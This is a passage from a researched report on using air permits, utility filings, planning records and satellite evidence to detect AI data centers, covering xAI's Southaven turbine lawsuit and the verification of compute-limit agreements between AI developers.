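The second reason for the exemption, that the turbines are temporary, has less support. Mississippi's rules list 15 exemptions from the permit requirement, for things like recreational heaters and restaurant equipment, and none depends on how long a machine stays at a site. The owner of a temporary facility still needs a permit under the rules, though the state can issue one that covers several locations. According to the NAACP, neither xAI nor the state cited any law for a temporary exemption.

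The NAACP also disputes that the plant is temporary, pointing to concrete pads, 17 transformers, and gas, water and electric lines running to each turbine. Gravel or timber mats would have been cheaper if xAI planned to leave soon. This evidence is weaker than the wording of the rules, because a company could build solid foundations for temporary machines and reuse them for permanent ones.

If a time limit applied to each turbine separately, a company could replace every turbine after 11 months and run a large power plant for years without a permit. The plant would never enter the permit record, so outsiders would not find it there.

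### The ruling of October 30, 2026

Judge Debra Brown of the federal district court in northern Mississippi rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources under the state's air plan, which adopts the relevant federal rules.

xAI had also argued that it relied on the state's letter. Brown found that the regulator had "fairly notified" the company of its position but that the court was not bound by it, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The letter helps explain why xAI thought it could go ahead, but it doesn't make the turbines legal.

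The ruling lets the lawsuit continue but does not decide whether xAI broke the law. The mobile-source exemption was xAI's main justification for having no permit, so the company would now have to find another justification or win on appeal. If the ruling stands, companies in Mississippi will find it harder to keep a power plant out of the permit files by putting it on trailers. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow the ruling, although they would be interpreting many of the same federal definitions.

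### The Justice Department's attempt to end the suit

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters when the government does not. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked to join the NAACP's case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it. *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) cites the Act's provision that the federal government may join a citizen suit at any time. The department argues that joining gives it the rights of an original plaintiff, including the right to drop the case before the defendant has answered. It also argues that the Constitution gives the power to enforce federal law to the executive branch, so a private group cannot continue the case over the government's objection.

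The department also cited national security. A Pentagon official said that xAI's Grok is one of only three advanced AI models suitable for critical operations on classified networks, and that limits on its energy supply or computing would severely affect many military tools. Mississippi also opposed the suit, warning that a shutdown would disrupt its economy. In July the EPA's administrator joined the effort, correcting an apparent mistake in the original motion, according to *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026).

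On October 19, Brown let the government join the case but refused to let it dismiss the suit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The constitutional disagreement is partly about whom the penalties serve. The Justice Department stresses that the money would go only to the US Treasury, which makes the suit look like federal enforcement. In her October 30 ruling, Brown reasoned that the plaintiffs are suing in their own name over harm to themselves, and that the penalties help remedy that harm.

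According to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026), the government tried again to stop the suit four days after the first ruling. It filed its own complaint, asking Brown to declare that the suit cannot go ahead over the government's objection. It had also asked a federal appeals court to pause the case, and xAI supported that request.

The financial penalties are small for a company of this size. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation, so one violation lasting a year would cost about $45 million. *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (Daly and Condon, 2026) puts the cost of the data center at $20 billion, so the penalty would be roughly 0.2% of that. An order to turn off the turbines until xAI has permits would be a much greater threat.

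The lawsuit has partly replaced the missing permit file for outsiders. The court record lists the turbines' models, ratings and arrival dates, which is more detail than some air permits provide. But the record became public more than eight months after the first turbines arrived, and only because a group had the lawyers and aircraft to gather the evidence. If the government could end such suits whenever it supported the project, court records would be least reliable for the AI clusters it considers most important.

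### Permits by rule in Texas

In Texas, a permit by rule sets standard conditions in advance for a type of small polluter. A company whose equipment meets them is authorized without an individual review or public notice, so it can have a valid permit that hardly anyone outside the agency has noticed.

"Small" refers to pollution, not power. According to Floodlight, the developers of the Stargate site in Abilene used these lighter permits for ten gas turbines and 62 diesel generators, although the generator count may be wrong. The ten turbines can supply 360.5 MW, almost 1.5 times the capacity that xAI's Memphis permit covers.

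A plant that large can count as a minor source if its exhaust is clean enough. To stay below the 250-ton threshold, Abilene's turbines would have to emit less than 0.7 tons of nitrogen oxides a year for each megawatt. The 27 turbines in Southaven had the potential to emit 3.5 tons per megawatt, five times that limit. Good pollution controls benefit the neighbors, but they can also exempt a very large power plant from the process through which the neighbors would have learned about it.

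Floodlight counted at least 38 Texas data centers with minor permits. They are allowed an average of about 55 diesel generators each. If those generators are about as large as Virginia's, they total roughly 5.5 GW.

These records contain little detail, but they exist before the equipment runs. An outsider who already suspects a company is building in a particular county can search for them and may find the number and type of machines.

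Using a permit by rule is not evidence of secrecy. The state created it so that the agency wouldn't have to review every small generator, and a company that qualifies has little reason to choose a slower process. Some companies seem to design projects to stay within the limits, as CyrusOne's estimate for Whitney suggests, but avoiding a year of review is enough reason to do that, even for a company that has publicly announced its project.

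### Splitting a site into several minor sources

A company can also stay below a threshold by dividing a project. Suppose a data center needs two gas plants, each with the potential to emit 200 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Together they could emit 400 tons, which is above the 250-ton threshold for a full federal review. If the agency treats them as separate sources, each is below the threshold and can get a minor permit.

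Federal rules are meant to prevent this. They generally combine equipment into one source if it belongs to the same industrial category, is on the same or adjoining land and is under common control. Common control can be hard to judge at a data center, where one company may own the buildings, another the power plant and a third the chips. A contract between them may determine who controls the turbines, and the public may never see it.

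Abilene has examples of both kinds of division, by owner and by time. VoltaGrid registered its gas engines separately from the data center they will supply. At the Stargate site, the first ten turbines got minor permits, and Crusoe later applied for a much larger plant that is going through full review. If the developers had applied for everything at once in 2024, the public would have had a chance to comment on the first ten turbines as well.

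Neither example shows that a company split a project to avoid review. Specialist companies often build power plants for data centers, and the Stargate site grew as its developers found more customers. Regulators can combine phases that are really one project, but they need evidence of what the company planned when it first applied. Purchase orders for turbines would help, since manufacturers' waiting lists force companies to order early.

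When a project is divided among several applications, someone who finds only the first, such as the one for Abilene's first ten turbines, will underestimate the site. The best precaution is to search by location as well as by company and to add up all the equipment within a few miles, although some of it may serve another customer.

In Southaven, one company had two sets of turbines at the same address, and only the planned set went through the permit process. Adding up the permits would have missed the turbines already running, which had no permits.

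### Building before approval

Mississippi requires a permit before construction begins, even for a minor source. When the work is finished, the owner must certify that it matches the permit before starting the equipment. A normal project therefore leaves an application, a permit and a certificate of construction, and the certificate gives outsiders a fairly good idea of when the plant can start. The first turbines in Southaven left none of these records. Under the state's rules, a later permit doesn't excuse a company for building without one.

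For major sources, the federal definition of construction covers only permanent physical work on the equipment that will pollute, including its foundations and underground pipes. Ordering a turbine doesn't count, so a company can commit hundreds of millions of dollars before it has permission to install anything. The NAACP argues that the pads and supply lines in Southaven clearly counted as construction.

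In May 2026, the EPA proposed letting companies start early on the parts of a facility that emit nothing. This would not have made xAI's plant legal, because a developer would still need a permit to install and run the turbines.

The two federal changes of 2026 would affect the permit record in opposite ways. The January rule makes it harder to treat a portable turbine as exempt, so the permit files should include some power plants that they would otherwise have missed. The May proposal would leave the number of permits about the same, but they would come later in a project, when an agency may also find it harder to refuse them. Outsiders who now treat an air permit as an early sign of construction would then have to look first for building registrations, grading permits and satellite images of the data halls, and then check whether anyone had applied for a permit to power them.

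## How early and how completely filings reveal new sites

Lead time is the interval between the first public filing that reveals a site and the date the site starts computing. It will probably be two to three years for Hyperion, but it was negative for xAI's first Memphis data center, where the chips were already running when the first informative filing appeared.

### Lead times at four sites

| Site | Construction start | First informative filing | What it was | First computing | Lead time |
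|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | May 31, 2024 | July 22, 2024 | State building registration | September 26, 2025 | 14 months |
| Hyperion | December 20, 2024 | October 30, 2024 | Utility's application for gas plants | January 2028 (forecast) | 38 months (forecast) |
| Memphis (Colossus 1) | April 24, 2024 | November 7, 2024 | Federal power company's approval of grid power | August 11, 2024 | None; the filing came 3 months late |
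| Southaven (Colossus 2) | February 28, 2025 | May 2025 | Memphis utility's document on power requests | October 19, 2025 | About 5 months |

Epoch AI estimated the construction and computing dates, largely from satellite images and company statements. The table excludes filings that gave no real indication of an AI data center. With a looser standard, the 2021 announcement of a Bitcoin campus would give Abilene a lead time of 45 months, and the parish vote on tax breaks for an unknown company would give Hyperion about 41 months.

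Only Hyperion's filing came before construction, by about seven weeks. Abilene's came about seven weeks after land clearing began and four days after Crusoe's announcement, which appears in insideHPC's *Crusoe to Build 200MW AI Data Center, Then Expand at 1.2 GW* (2024).

For Memphis, Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists a power disclosure and a turbine permit dated May and July 2025, at least nine months after the first chips started. Earlier building permits may exist because xAI converted an old Electrolux factory there, but a permit to renovate a factory would not necessarily have suggested an AI cluster.

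The May 2025 document gave more warning of Colossus 2. According to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, it shows the Memphis utility was studying options from 260 MW to 1.1 GW for the site, although xAI had not made a final request. The Southaven turbine application came in August, only eight weeks before the first cluster started.

The differences mostly follow from how each company got its power. Meta needed Entergy to build power plants, and Entergy had to ask permission years ahead. xAI brought in its own turbines. Filings are likely to give less warning when a company spends less time waiting for a utility.

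Hyperion's lead time could still shrink. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* bases the January 2028 date on a Meta blog post, but satellite images from April 2026 show two buildings with finished roofs and much of their cooling equipment. Epoch AI also expected grid equipment for a 1.8 GW load to be in service by December 1, 2026. If the power and cooling are ready, computing could begin well before 2028.

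### Construction times and delays

Epoch AI dates the start of construction from the first visible work on the land. Unless it has better evidence, it assumes a building starts operating 150 days after the roof is complete, which leaves time to install and connect racks. If the cooling or power equipment is missing by then, Epoch AI waits for evidence that it has arrived.

In November 2025, Epoch AI put the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power at between 1 and 3.6 years. The low end was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, which took longer. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists the site at 490 MW of IT power in early April 2026 and 946 MW in mid-June, so it must have passed 1 GW of facility power between 13 and 16 months after land clearing began.

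Colossus 2 was one of five sites that Epoch AI had expected to pass 1 GW by July 2026, and at least three were late. Abilene, due in July, reached 1 GW around November 1. Meta's Prometheus, due in May, must be well short of 1 GW, because it is not among the five largest sites in Epoch AI's current ranking by IT power, and the fifth has 473 MW. The Prometheus forecast was wrong partly because it had included the wrong buildings.

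Filings also contain forecasts. When Crusoe registered the interior work at Abilene, it gave the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation a completion date for each building. The table compares four of these dates with Epoch AI's estimates of when the buildings started operating.

| Building | Registered completion date | Estimated start of operation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 15, 2025 | September 26, 2025 | 11 days |
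| 4 | March 21, 2026 | May 23, 2026 | 9 weeks |
| 6 | May 26, 2026 | September 10, 2026 | 15 weeks |
| 7 | June 2, 2026 | November 1, 2026 | 22 weeks |

The gap grew with each building in the table. Some of it is not delay, because the registered date is for construction and the chips may be installed afterward. The September date is also the day Oracle told investors it had delivered the building, and the delivery itself may have happened earlier. Building 2 would appear exactly on time, but only because Epoch AI took its operating date from the registration.

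Registrations for the Stargate site in Shackelford County give completion dates as late as May 2028. Epoch AI adds six months to the registered dates to estimate when each building will be operational. The Abilene buildings suggest this allowance is reasonable, if slightly long.

Some delays come from a change of plan. In January 2025, Microsoft paused early work on the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Data Center Dynamics reported that Microsoft told Wisconsin Public Radio it was considering how "recent changes in technology" might affect the design. Global Construction Review's *Microsoft green lights second phase of “world’s most powerful AI” data centre* reports that the company later committed another $4 billion to the site, for a total of $7.3 billion.

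By May 2026, builders were regrading the land for nine buildings in place of the original design. A site plan from before the pause would therefore show buildings that Microsoft no longer intends to build. Epoch AI had expected the whole site to be finished in September 2027, but its *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now estimates May 2028. The first building opened on April 16, 2026, only a few weeks later than forecast.

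The grid operator's plans for the same site were less accurate. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest, had planned for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant in 2026. The one building operating by July had 369 MW of IT power, or perhaps 440 MW of facility power. Epoch AI does not expect the next building to operate until February 2027.

### What Epoch AI's 46% measures

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's installed AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026. The calculation is a simple ratio:

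coverage = H100-equivalents at tracked sites ÷ H100-equivalents installed worldwide

In November 2025, Epoch AI's 13 sites had about 2.5 million H100-equivalents out of roughly 15 million delivered to customers worldwide, a share Epoch AI rounded to 15%. The world total comes from a separate database of chips sold by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates because exact sales figures are often unavailable, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

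The uncertainty is large because the ratio's numerator and denominator are both estimates. The latest figure has a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, so the world could have 1.3 to 3.3 times as much capacity as Epoch AI has found.

Most of the increase since 2025 probably reflects more searching rather than more disclosure. Epoch AI listed 13 sites, all in the United States, before expanding to 86 in September 2026, when it estimated its coverage at 44%. It now lists 96, but the ten extra sites raised coverage by only about two percentage points, partly because the world total was also growing.

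Epoch AI usually learns of a site from the news, a company announcement, social media or another database, and then uses permits to work out its size and schedule, so the 46% figure is not the share of AI computing that filings reveal. In Mississippi, for example, Epoch AI started from a New York Times report that mentioned Amazon data centers. It then searched satellite images of Madison County and recognized the buildings because they looked like ones Amazon had built in Indiana.

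The other 54% is not necessarily secret, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Some of the missing capacity may be in buildings that appear in public permit databases but that nobody has matched to AI chips.

### Small sites, leased space and older buildings

Sites below 100 MW attract less press coverage and are harder to spot from above, but twenty sites with 41 MW of IT power each could hold as many chips as Abilene. In the United States, each would probably have a permit for its backup generators. Business Insider's search of such permits found 1,416 data centers, almost 15 times as many as Epoch AI tracks worldwide. However, a generator permit does not show whether the building contains AI chips or ordinary servers.

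Leased space is even harder to detect from filings. A company that rents part of an existing data center may not need new permits, because the landlord already has the generators and the grid connection. The existing permits list the landlord rather than the tenant.

Even an entire site can switch to a new user this way. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, which xAI had built for itself. Epoch AI's satellite image from June 15 shows no major changes since February, apart from some new solar panels. Cleanview, citing a SpaceX securities filing, reports that the contracts for the two Colossus sites run until May 2029 at $1.25 billion a month, but that either side can leave with 90 days' notice. The main user of a very large AI cluster could therefore change again within about three months, without any construction visible to outsiders.

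The same securities filing is unusually informative about hardware. It lists about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 MW for the first cluster at Colossus 2, but it came out in 2026, months after the cluster had started.

AI data centers in older buildings are easy to miss because no land is cleared, which is usually the first sign of a new site. The conversion of the Electrolux factory in Memphis began with a new road. If a company replaces ordinary servers with AI chips in a data center it already owns, it may have to upgrade the cooling and power supply, but the records will describe alterations to an existing building.

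Outsiders can also undercount equipment at a site they are watching closely. When the NAACP sued over the Southaven turbines in April 2026, its satellite evidence showed 33 of them. State regulators later confirmed 46, according to Cleanview.

### Chinese approvals and tenders

In China, project documents sometimes list the type and number of chips, which American filings leave out. But these documents are much less reliable as evidence that the chips exist.

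In July 2025, Bloomberg published an investigation of planned data centers in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai. Its reporters used local governments' investment approvals, tenders (invitations to bid for work) and company filings. Local governments approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. By June 2025, at least seven were under construction or had won contracts to supply AI computing.

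The documents described plans for more than 115,000 Nvidia chips that US export rules barred from China. According to 3DTested, one company, Nyocor, planned to install 625 servers with about 5,000 H100 chips, starting with 250 servers. With those counts, a reader could skip most of the steps needed to estimate capacity from megawatts.

But Bloomberg found no evidence that the companies had obtained the chips, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. US officials also doubted that China could get so many. A local government can approve a project that lists banned hardware whether or not the developer has a supplier, much as TCEQ approved Fermi's gas plant in Texas before Fermi had a tenant. Even if the developers had bought every chip, they would have had about a ninth of Abilene's present capacity.

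Procurement contracts are better evidence, since a buyer has agreed to pay. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reviewed Chinese contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted American AI chips for about $1.7 million. Buyers often hid the chips in large orders with many products and vendors, so finding them probably requires reading public contracts carefully. The count is weak evidence about private companies, which may have no reason to publish their contracts.

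Chinese construction projects also need environmental assessments, which could describe a data center's generators and cooling, but developers of projects with little expected impact only have to register online. Summaries of Bloomberg's investigation do not list assessments among its sources.

### Huawei's Horinger site

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest known AI data centers, and most of the evidence about it comes from satellites. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) identified four buildings with dense cooling equipment and estimated that these could support 286 MW of IT power. They excluded similar-looking buildings in another part of the campus because those had far fewer cooling towers.

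They checked whether the buildings were running by looking for water vapor above the cooling towers and for colored "ghosts" around the fans, which indicate that the blades are moving. They concluded that three of the four were operating, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000).

A local government announcement reported a "completion acceptance filing" for the fourth building around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* allows three more months for installing servers, which puts the start of operation in late December. The announcement therefore gave about three months' warning that the building would start operating, but it came almost three years after land clearing began.

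About 76% of the racks in the wider Horinger development area are reportedly in use, so Epoch AI reduces its capacity estimate for the four buildings from the full 286 MW to 216 MW. If Huawei's buildings are fuller than the area's average, the estimate is too low.

Chip sales give a rough idea of how much remains to be found. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger had about 11% of them by August. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger site with 123,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 160,000 910C chips. Together the two sites would hold less than a third of the chips sold. Some of the rest are probably at Huawei's Wuhu campus, but many must be in places that outsiders have not identified or studied.

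Announced plans fill that gap poorly. Operating projects in Inner Mongolia account for only 7.46% of the region's planned investment, according to Trivium China (2026). This resembles the Texas grid queue. Some important projects become known only through leaks. Bloomberg's report on a roughly 1 GW DeepSeek data center in Ulanqab relied on people familiar with the project, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

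### Europe and the United Arab Emirates

The European Union collects much of the information an outsider would want but publishes little of it for individual sites. A 2023 energy efficiency directive requires operators to report every year on data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power. A 2024 regulation set up a European database for these reports, which cover each site's location, owner, operator, floor area, IT power, and energy and water use. At about 2.1 kW per chip, 500 kW powers only about 240 Blackwell chips, so the requirement would cover nearly any AI cluster large enough to matter.

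The regulation requires the European Commission and national governments to keep individual data centers' figures confidential. The public gets totals for countries and for the EU. The directive also requires operators to publish some information themselves, but they can leave out trade secrets, and data centers used only for defense or civil protection are exempt.

The reports would give little warning of a new site even to someone with full access, because they describe data centers that are already operating. Officials could use them to check how complete other databases are, but researchers outside government mostly cannot.

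In Britain, the best public source is usually the planning file. Local councils keep registers of planning applications, and most put them online with drawings and supporting reports. For a large data center, the reports may include noise and air quality studies that describe the generators. A planning file can reveal a site early, but it may not show who will use the chips or whether anyone will install them. The applicant may be a property developer with no tenant yet, and permission in England normally lapses if work has not started within three years.

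The United Arab Emirates publishes little that resembles an American utility docket or county permit database, so outsiders have to rely mainly on satellite images and on announcements that companies release when they choose. Epoch AI (2025) was still able to locate and analyze Stargate UAE.

### What a gap in the record means

Finding no filings is evidence that nothing is being built, but its strength depends on how likely a real site would have been to leave one. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is building a large AI cluster in some region, then searches and finds nothing:

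chance after an empty search = 0.2 × (1 − d) ÷ [0.2 × (1 − d) + 0.8]

*d* is the chance that the search would have found a real site. If *d* is 90%, the 20% falls to about 2%. If *d* is 30%, it falls to about 15%, so the outsider has learned little.

Epoch AI's 46% is a poor value for *d* because it measures computing capacity, not the number of sites, and Epoch AI has not searched everywhere. The chance of detection is probably much higher than 46% for a new gigawatt campus in the United States that depends on a utility, because such a project needs land, transmission lines and often new power plants. It is probably much lower for a 40 MW cluster in rented space, or for a site in a country that publishes few permits.

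A lack of records is better evidence that no project began two years ago than that none began last spring, since filings may be late and satellite images may not yet show much. A search of air permits and power approvals for Memphis in October 2024 would have missed Colossus, which was already running about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

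## What filings could prove about a promise between AI developers

Public filings are of little use in checking the AI companies' September 2026 commitment on audits and internal controls. A promise about computing capacity would be different. Suppose several developers promised not to build AI clusters above a stated size, or to declare them in advance. A developer that wanted to know from public records whether a rival was keeping its word might reason as follows:

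1. A forbidden training run needs a large new site.
2. A large new site needs approvals from public bodies.
3. Those approvals are public.
4. They identify the developer.
5. The planned capacity shows that the developer intends a forbidden run.

Finding no filings suggests that a developer kept its promise only if a forbidden training run would need a new site and the approvals for that site would be public. A filing points to a violation only if it identifies the right developer and the site has no innocent explanation. If each of these four conditions had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, all four would be true about 66% of the time.

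### Whether a forbidden run needs a new site

What filings could prove depends heavily on where the developers set the limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each limit. The times for 10²⁴ come from Scher and colleagues, and those for 10²⁷ are a thousand times longer.

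| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years |

At the higher limit, a developer unwilling to wait years would need about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 MW, a little less than one building at Abilene. A new site of that size in the United States would usually leave plenty of records. At the lower limit, 100 chips would be enough, and they would fit in a 12-meter container.

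Sites also become harder to find as technology improves. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year, which halves the power needed for a given run in about 18 months. They also estimate that training algorithms improve roughly threefold a year. Developers who wanted to prevent a certain level of capability would therefore have to keep lowering the limit, and rivals checking on them would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

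A developer could also spread one run over several small sites. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each replace one with 100,000. Each would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. In the United States each would probably still need a permit for its backup generators, but a 6 MW data center would hardly stand out among the hundreds already in the permit files. Splitting the run would cost more, 30% more in Scher and Thiergart's illustration, but they argue that a government determined to cheat could easily afford it.

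The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that advocates an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, is more optimistic about catching such a run. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of methods would make it highly unlikely that anyone could keep one secret. The two views are compatible because Scher and Thiergart mainly doubt that outsiders could find the buildings, and someone might still trace the chips or talk to the staff.

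Existing clusters are a bigger problem for relying on filings, because a developer can use them without building anything. The Abilene cluster, for example, could repeat the computation behind Grok 4 in about a week. Some developers mainly rent their computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and when Anthropic took over Colossus 1, almost nothing visibly changed at the site.

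A promise not to build new sites would also leave room for growth at existing ones. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that a data center already operating in Nebraska will grow from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028, while its IT power rises from 237 to 395 MW. It would then have about 4.5 times the computing capacity on 1.7 times the power. A rival that looked only for new sites would miss this growth.

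### Missing and private approvals

xAI ran a large gas plant at Southaven for months without an air permit, so a site can lack even an approval that seems essential. But the company bought land there, and a Memphis utility document showed that it was asking about grid power. To leave no record, a developer would have to avoid several offices, which is much harder than avoiding one.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that investigators could also search utility records for the steady, high demand typical of a data center, but a site that generates its own power would not appear in them. They add that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own power may make on-site plants normal. A site without a grid connection would then not look suspicious.

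Large sites that use the grid are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues note that ordinary commercial satellite images show the transmission lines serving big power users. A company could bury the lines, but the digging would be slow and visible. An on-site gas plant needs no such lines, but it gives off heat that a thermal camera can detect, as one did at Southaven.

Approvals are useful as evidence only if a rival can read them. Most requests for grid power in Texas are confidential, and the public files on Hyperion omit Meta's peak demand. A developer could also build in a country that publishes far less than the United States. A promise that covered only American sites would be easier to check from filings, but developers might respond by building their largest projects abroad.

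### Who will use a site and for what

A filing may name only a shell company or a landlord, and even the owner's name doesn't establish who uses the site. For example, Google owns the chips in Omaha, but Epoch AI's listing of Google DeepMind as the site's user is speculative.

An unnamed tenant is less of an obstacle when few companies could use the site. Perhaps half a dozen AI developers could use a new gigawatt campus, and if most of them had signed the promise, each could be asked whether it was the tenant. A false answer would be risky, because the tenant of a site that large tends to become known within a year or two.

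A site's purpose is harder to establish than its tenant. A developer could truthfully say it was building a data center to answer users' questions, then train a model there a year later. No air permit or utility contract could show that its plans had changed.

Evidence that a data center is training a model would have to come from inside the site or close to it. In synchronous training, the usual form, all the chips work through a step, exchange results and begin the next step together, so their power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a passive power meter can detect synchronous training even when the operator has hidden it in a workload declared as serving users. Only varying the amount of real work in each step weakened the detector. The method requires the operator's cooperation because someone has to install the meter.

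Scher and Thiergart favor a physical limit on how chips communicate. Groups of, say, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but very slow links to the rest of the site. The slow links could carry text to users but not the much larger updates that training requires. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing the developer's code.

### How far a search should change a rival's estimate

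Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival is secretly building a forbidden cluster. If the rival is building one, a search has a 70% chance of finding a filing that seems to reveal it. If not, the search still has a 5% chance of finding a misleading filing, such as a permit for another company's site. These numbers are invented for illustration.

chance after a find = 0.05 × 0.70 ÷ (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 42%

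chance after an empty search = 0.05 × 0.30 ÷ (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 1.6%

Even when a fairly good search finds something, the probability that the rival is cheating is still below 50%, because honest rivals are so much more common. Out of 1,000 rivals like this one, 50 would be cheating and the search would catch 35 of them. It would also raise a false alarm about 48 of the 950 honest ones, so only 35 of the 83 finds, or 42%, would be real.

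The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Situation | Chance before the search | Chance of a find if the rival is building | Chance of a find if it is not | Chance after a find | Chance after an empty search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 5% | 70% | 5% | 42% | 1.6% |
| Many similar sites under construction | 5% | 70% | 20% | 16% | 1.9% |
| Small or rented site | 5% | 20% | 5% | 17% | 4.2% |
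| Little trust at the start | 30% | 70% | 5% | 86% | 12% |

The second row is probably closer to the United States today than the first. Companies are planning so many large data centers that a search will often turn up one with no known tenant. Some, like Fermi's site in Texas, may never have one. The last row shows why filings are a poor substitute for trust. A developer that starts out suspicious would still put the chance of cheating at 12% after finding nothing, which might be enough to make it cheat as well.

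A site that left no public filing in March may well have left none by June, so a second search would probably miss it too. If the two searches were independent, a second empty one would cut the 1.6% to about 0.5%, but the actual reduction is probably smaller. Similarly, an air permit and a utility case for the same site are good evidence that the site is real, but together they may reveal no more about its tenant than either does alone.

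A 42% chance justifies asking the rival for an explanation, or for an inspection if the agreement allows one, but it would be a poor reason to abandon the agreement.

### What verification researchers expect from public records

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that developers use their declared computing as they claim and checking that nobody has undeclared computing. It describes six largely independent layers of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers that depend on people could start soon, while the technical ones still need substantial research.

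Baker and colleagues list open-source information, such as news reports and social media posts, among 15 methods that supplement their six main ones. These are methods that a determined cheat could get around or that cover too little on their own. Permits and utility filings are not among the six and presumably belong with the supplementary methods. Such information is most useful for choosing which sites to inspect.

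Trying to hide a data center can also expose a developer that breaks the promise. A developer might put one underwater to hide it from satellites, but few companies know how to build underwater data centers, and their employees could report it. It is also unclear whether anyone could build underwater at the scale that leading models require, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026).

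Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as an agreement's size limit fell, finding hidden chips would fail before stopping misuse of monitored chips or tracking new ones. Without deliberate concealment, most sites are detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW. If a developer is actively hiding sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

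The 10 MW figure is uncertain because it rests on a single study, which tested a computer program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort, or the tools of an intelligence agency, might reveal smaller sites. But the cooling equipment of a data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents looks much like that of a hospital or a supermarket.

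Power use has a similar limit as evidence. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments could look for large AI data centers by monitoring the grid and off-grid generation, but caution that about 500 data centers worldwide have more than 10 MW of capacity and that most data center power goes to ordinary computing. Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as very useful to international inspectors for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but do not count on it for smaller ones. They would send inspectors to any place with unexplained high power demand, including aluminum smelters, in case someone had converted one into a data center.

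Several of these researchers would rather track chips than buildings, because only a few factories can make advanced AI chips. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States and China could together locate 98.5% of existing chips. They would find most of these in giant data centers and trace the rest through sales records. The missing 1.5% would still be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide, or three quarters of the number at Abilene.

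Much of this literature is about governments that might spend billions of dollars hiding a project. A company that has made a promise to its competitors is a much weaker adversary. It needs permission from officials who have no stake in the promise, and it usually wants customers and investors to know it is growing. Scher and Thiergart think watching data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, or if the limit is above about 50,000 chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise suggests that open-source intelligence might work against rule-breakers who aren't hiding. xAI fit that description in Southaven, where it told the state about its turbines before the first one arrived.

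### Promises that filings can and cannot check

Filings are best suited to checking a promise that a developer would break by building a data center, because nobody then has to establish what the chips are doing, which is the weakest step in the argument. The table applies this to five possible promises, with sizes and dates that are only examples.

| Promise | What filings could reveal | Main gap |
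|---|---|---|
| Build no new US site above 500 MW before 2029 | Land, power supply and construction at a new site | Little warning if the developer brings its own turbines |
| Declare every new US site above 100 MW | A site missing from the declarations | Unnamed tenants |
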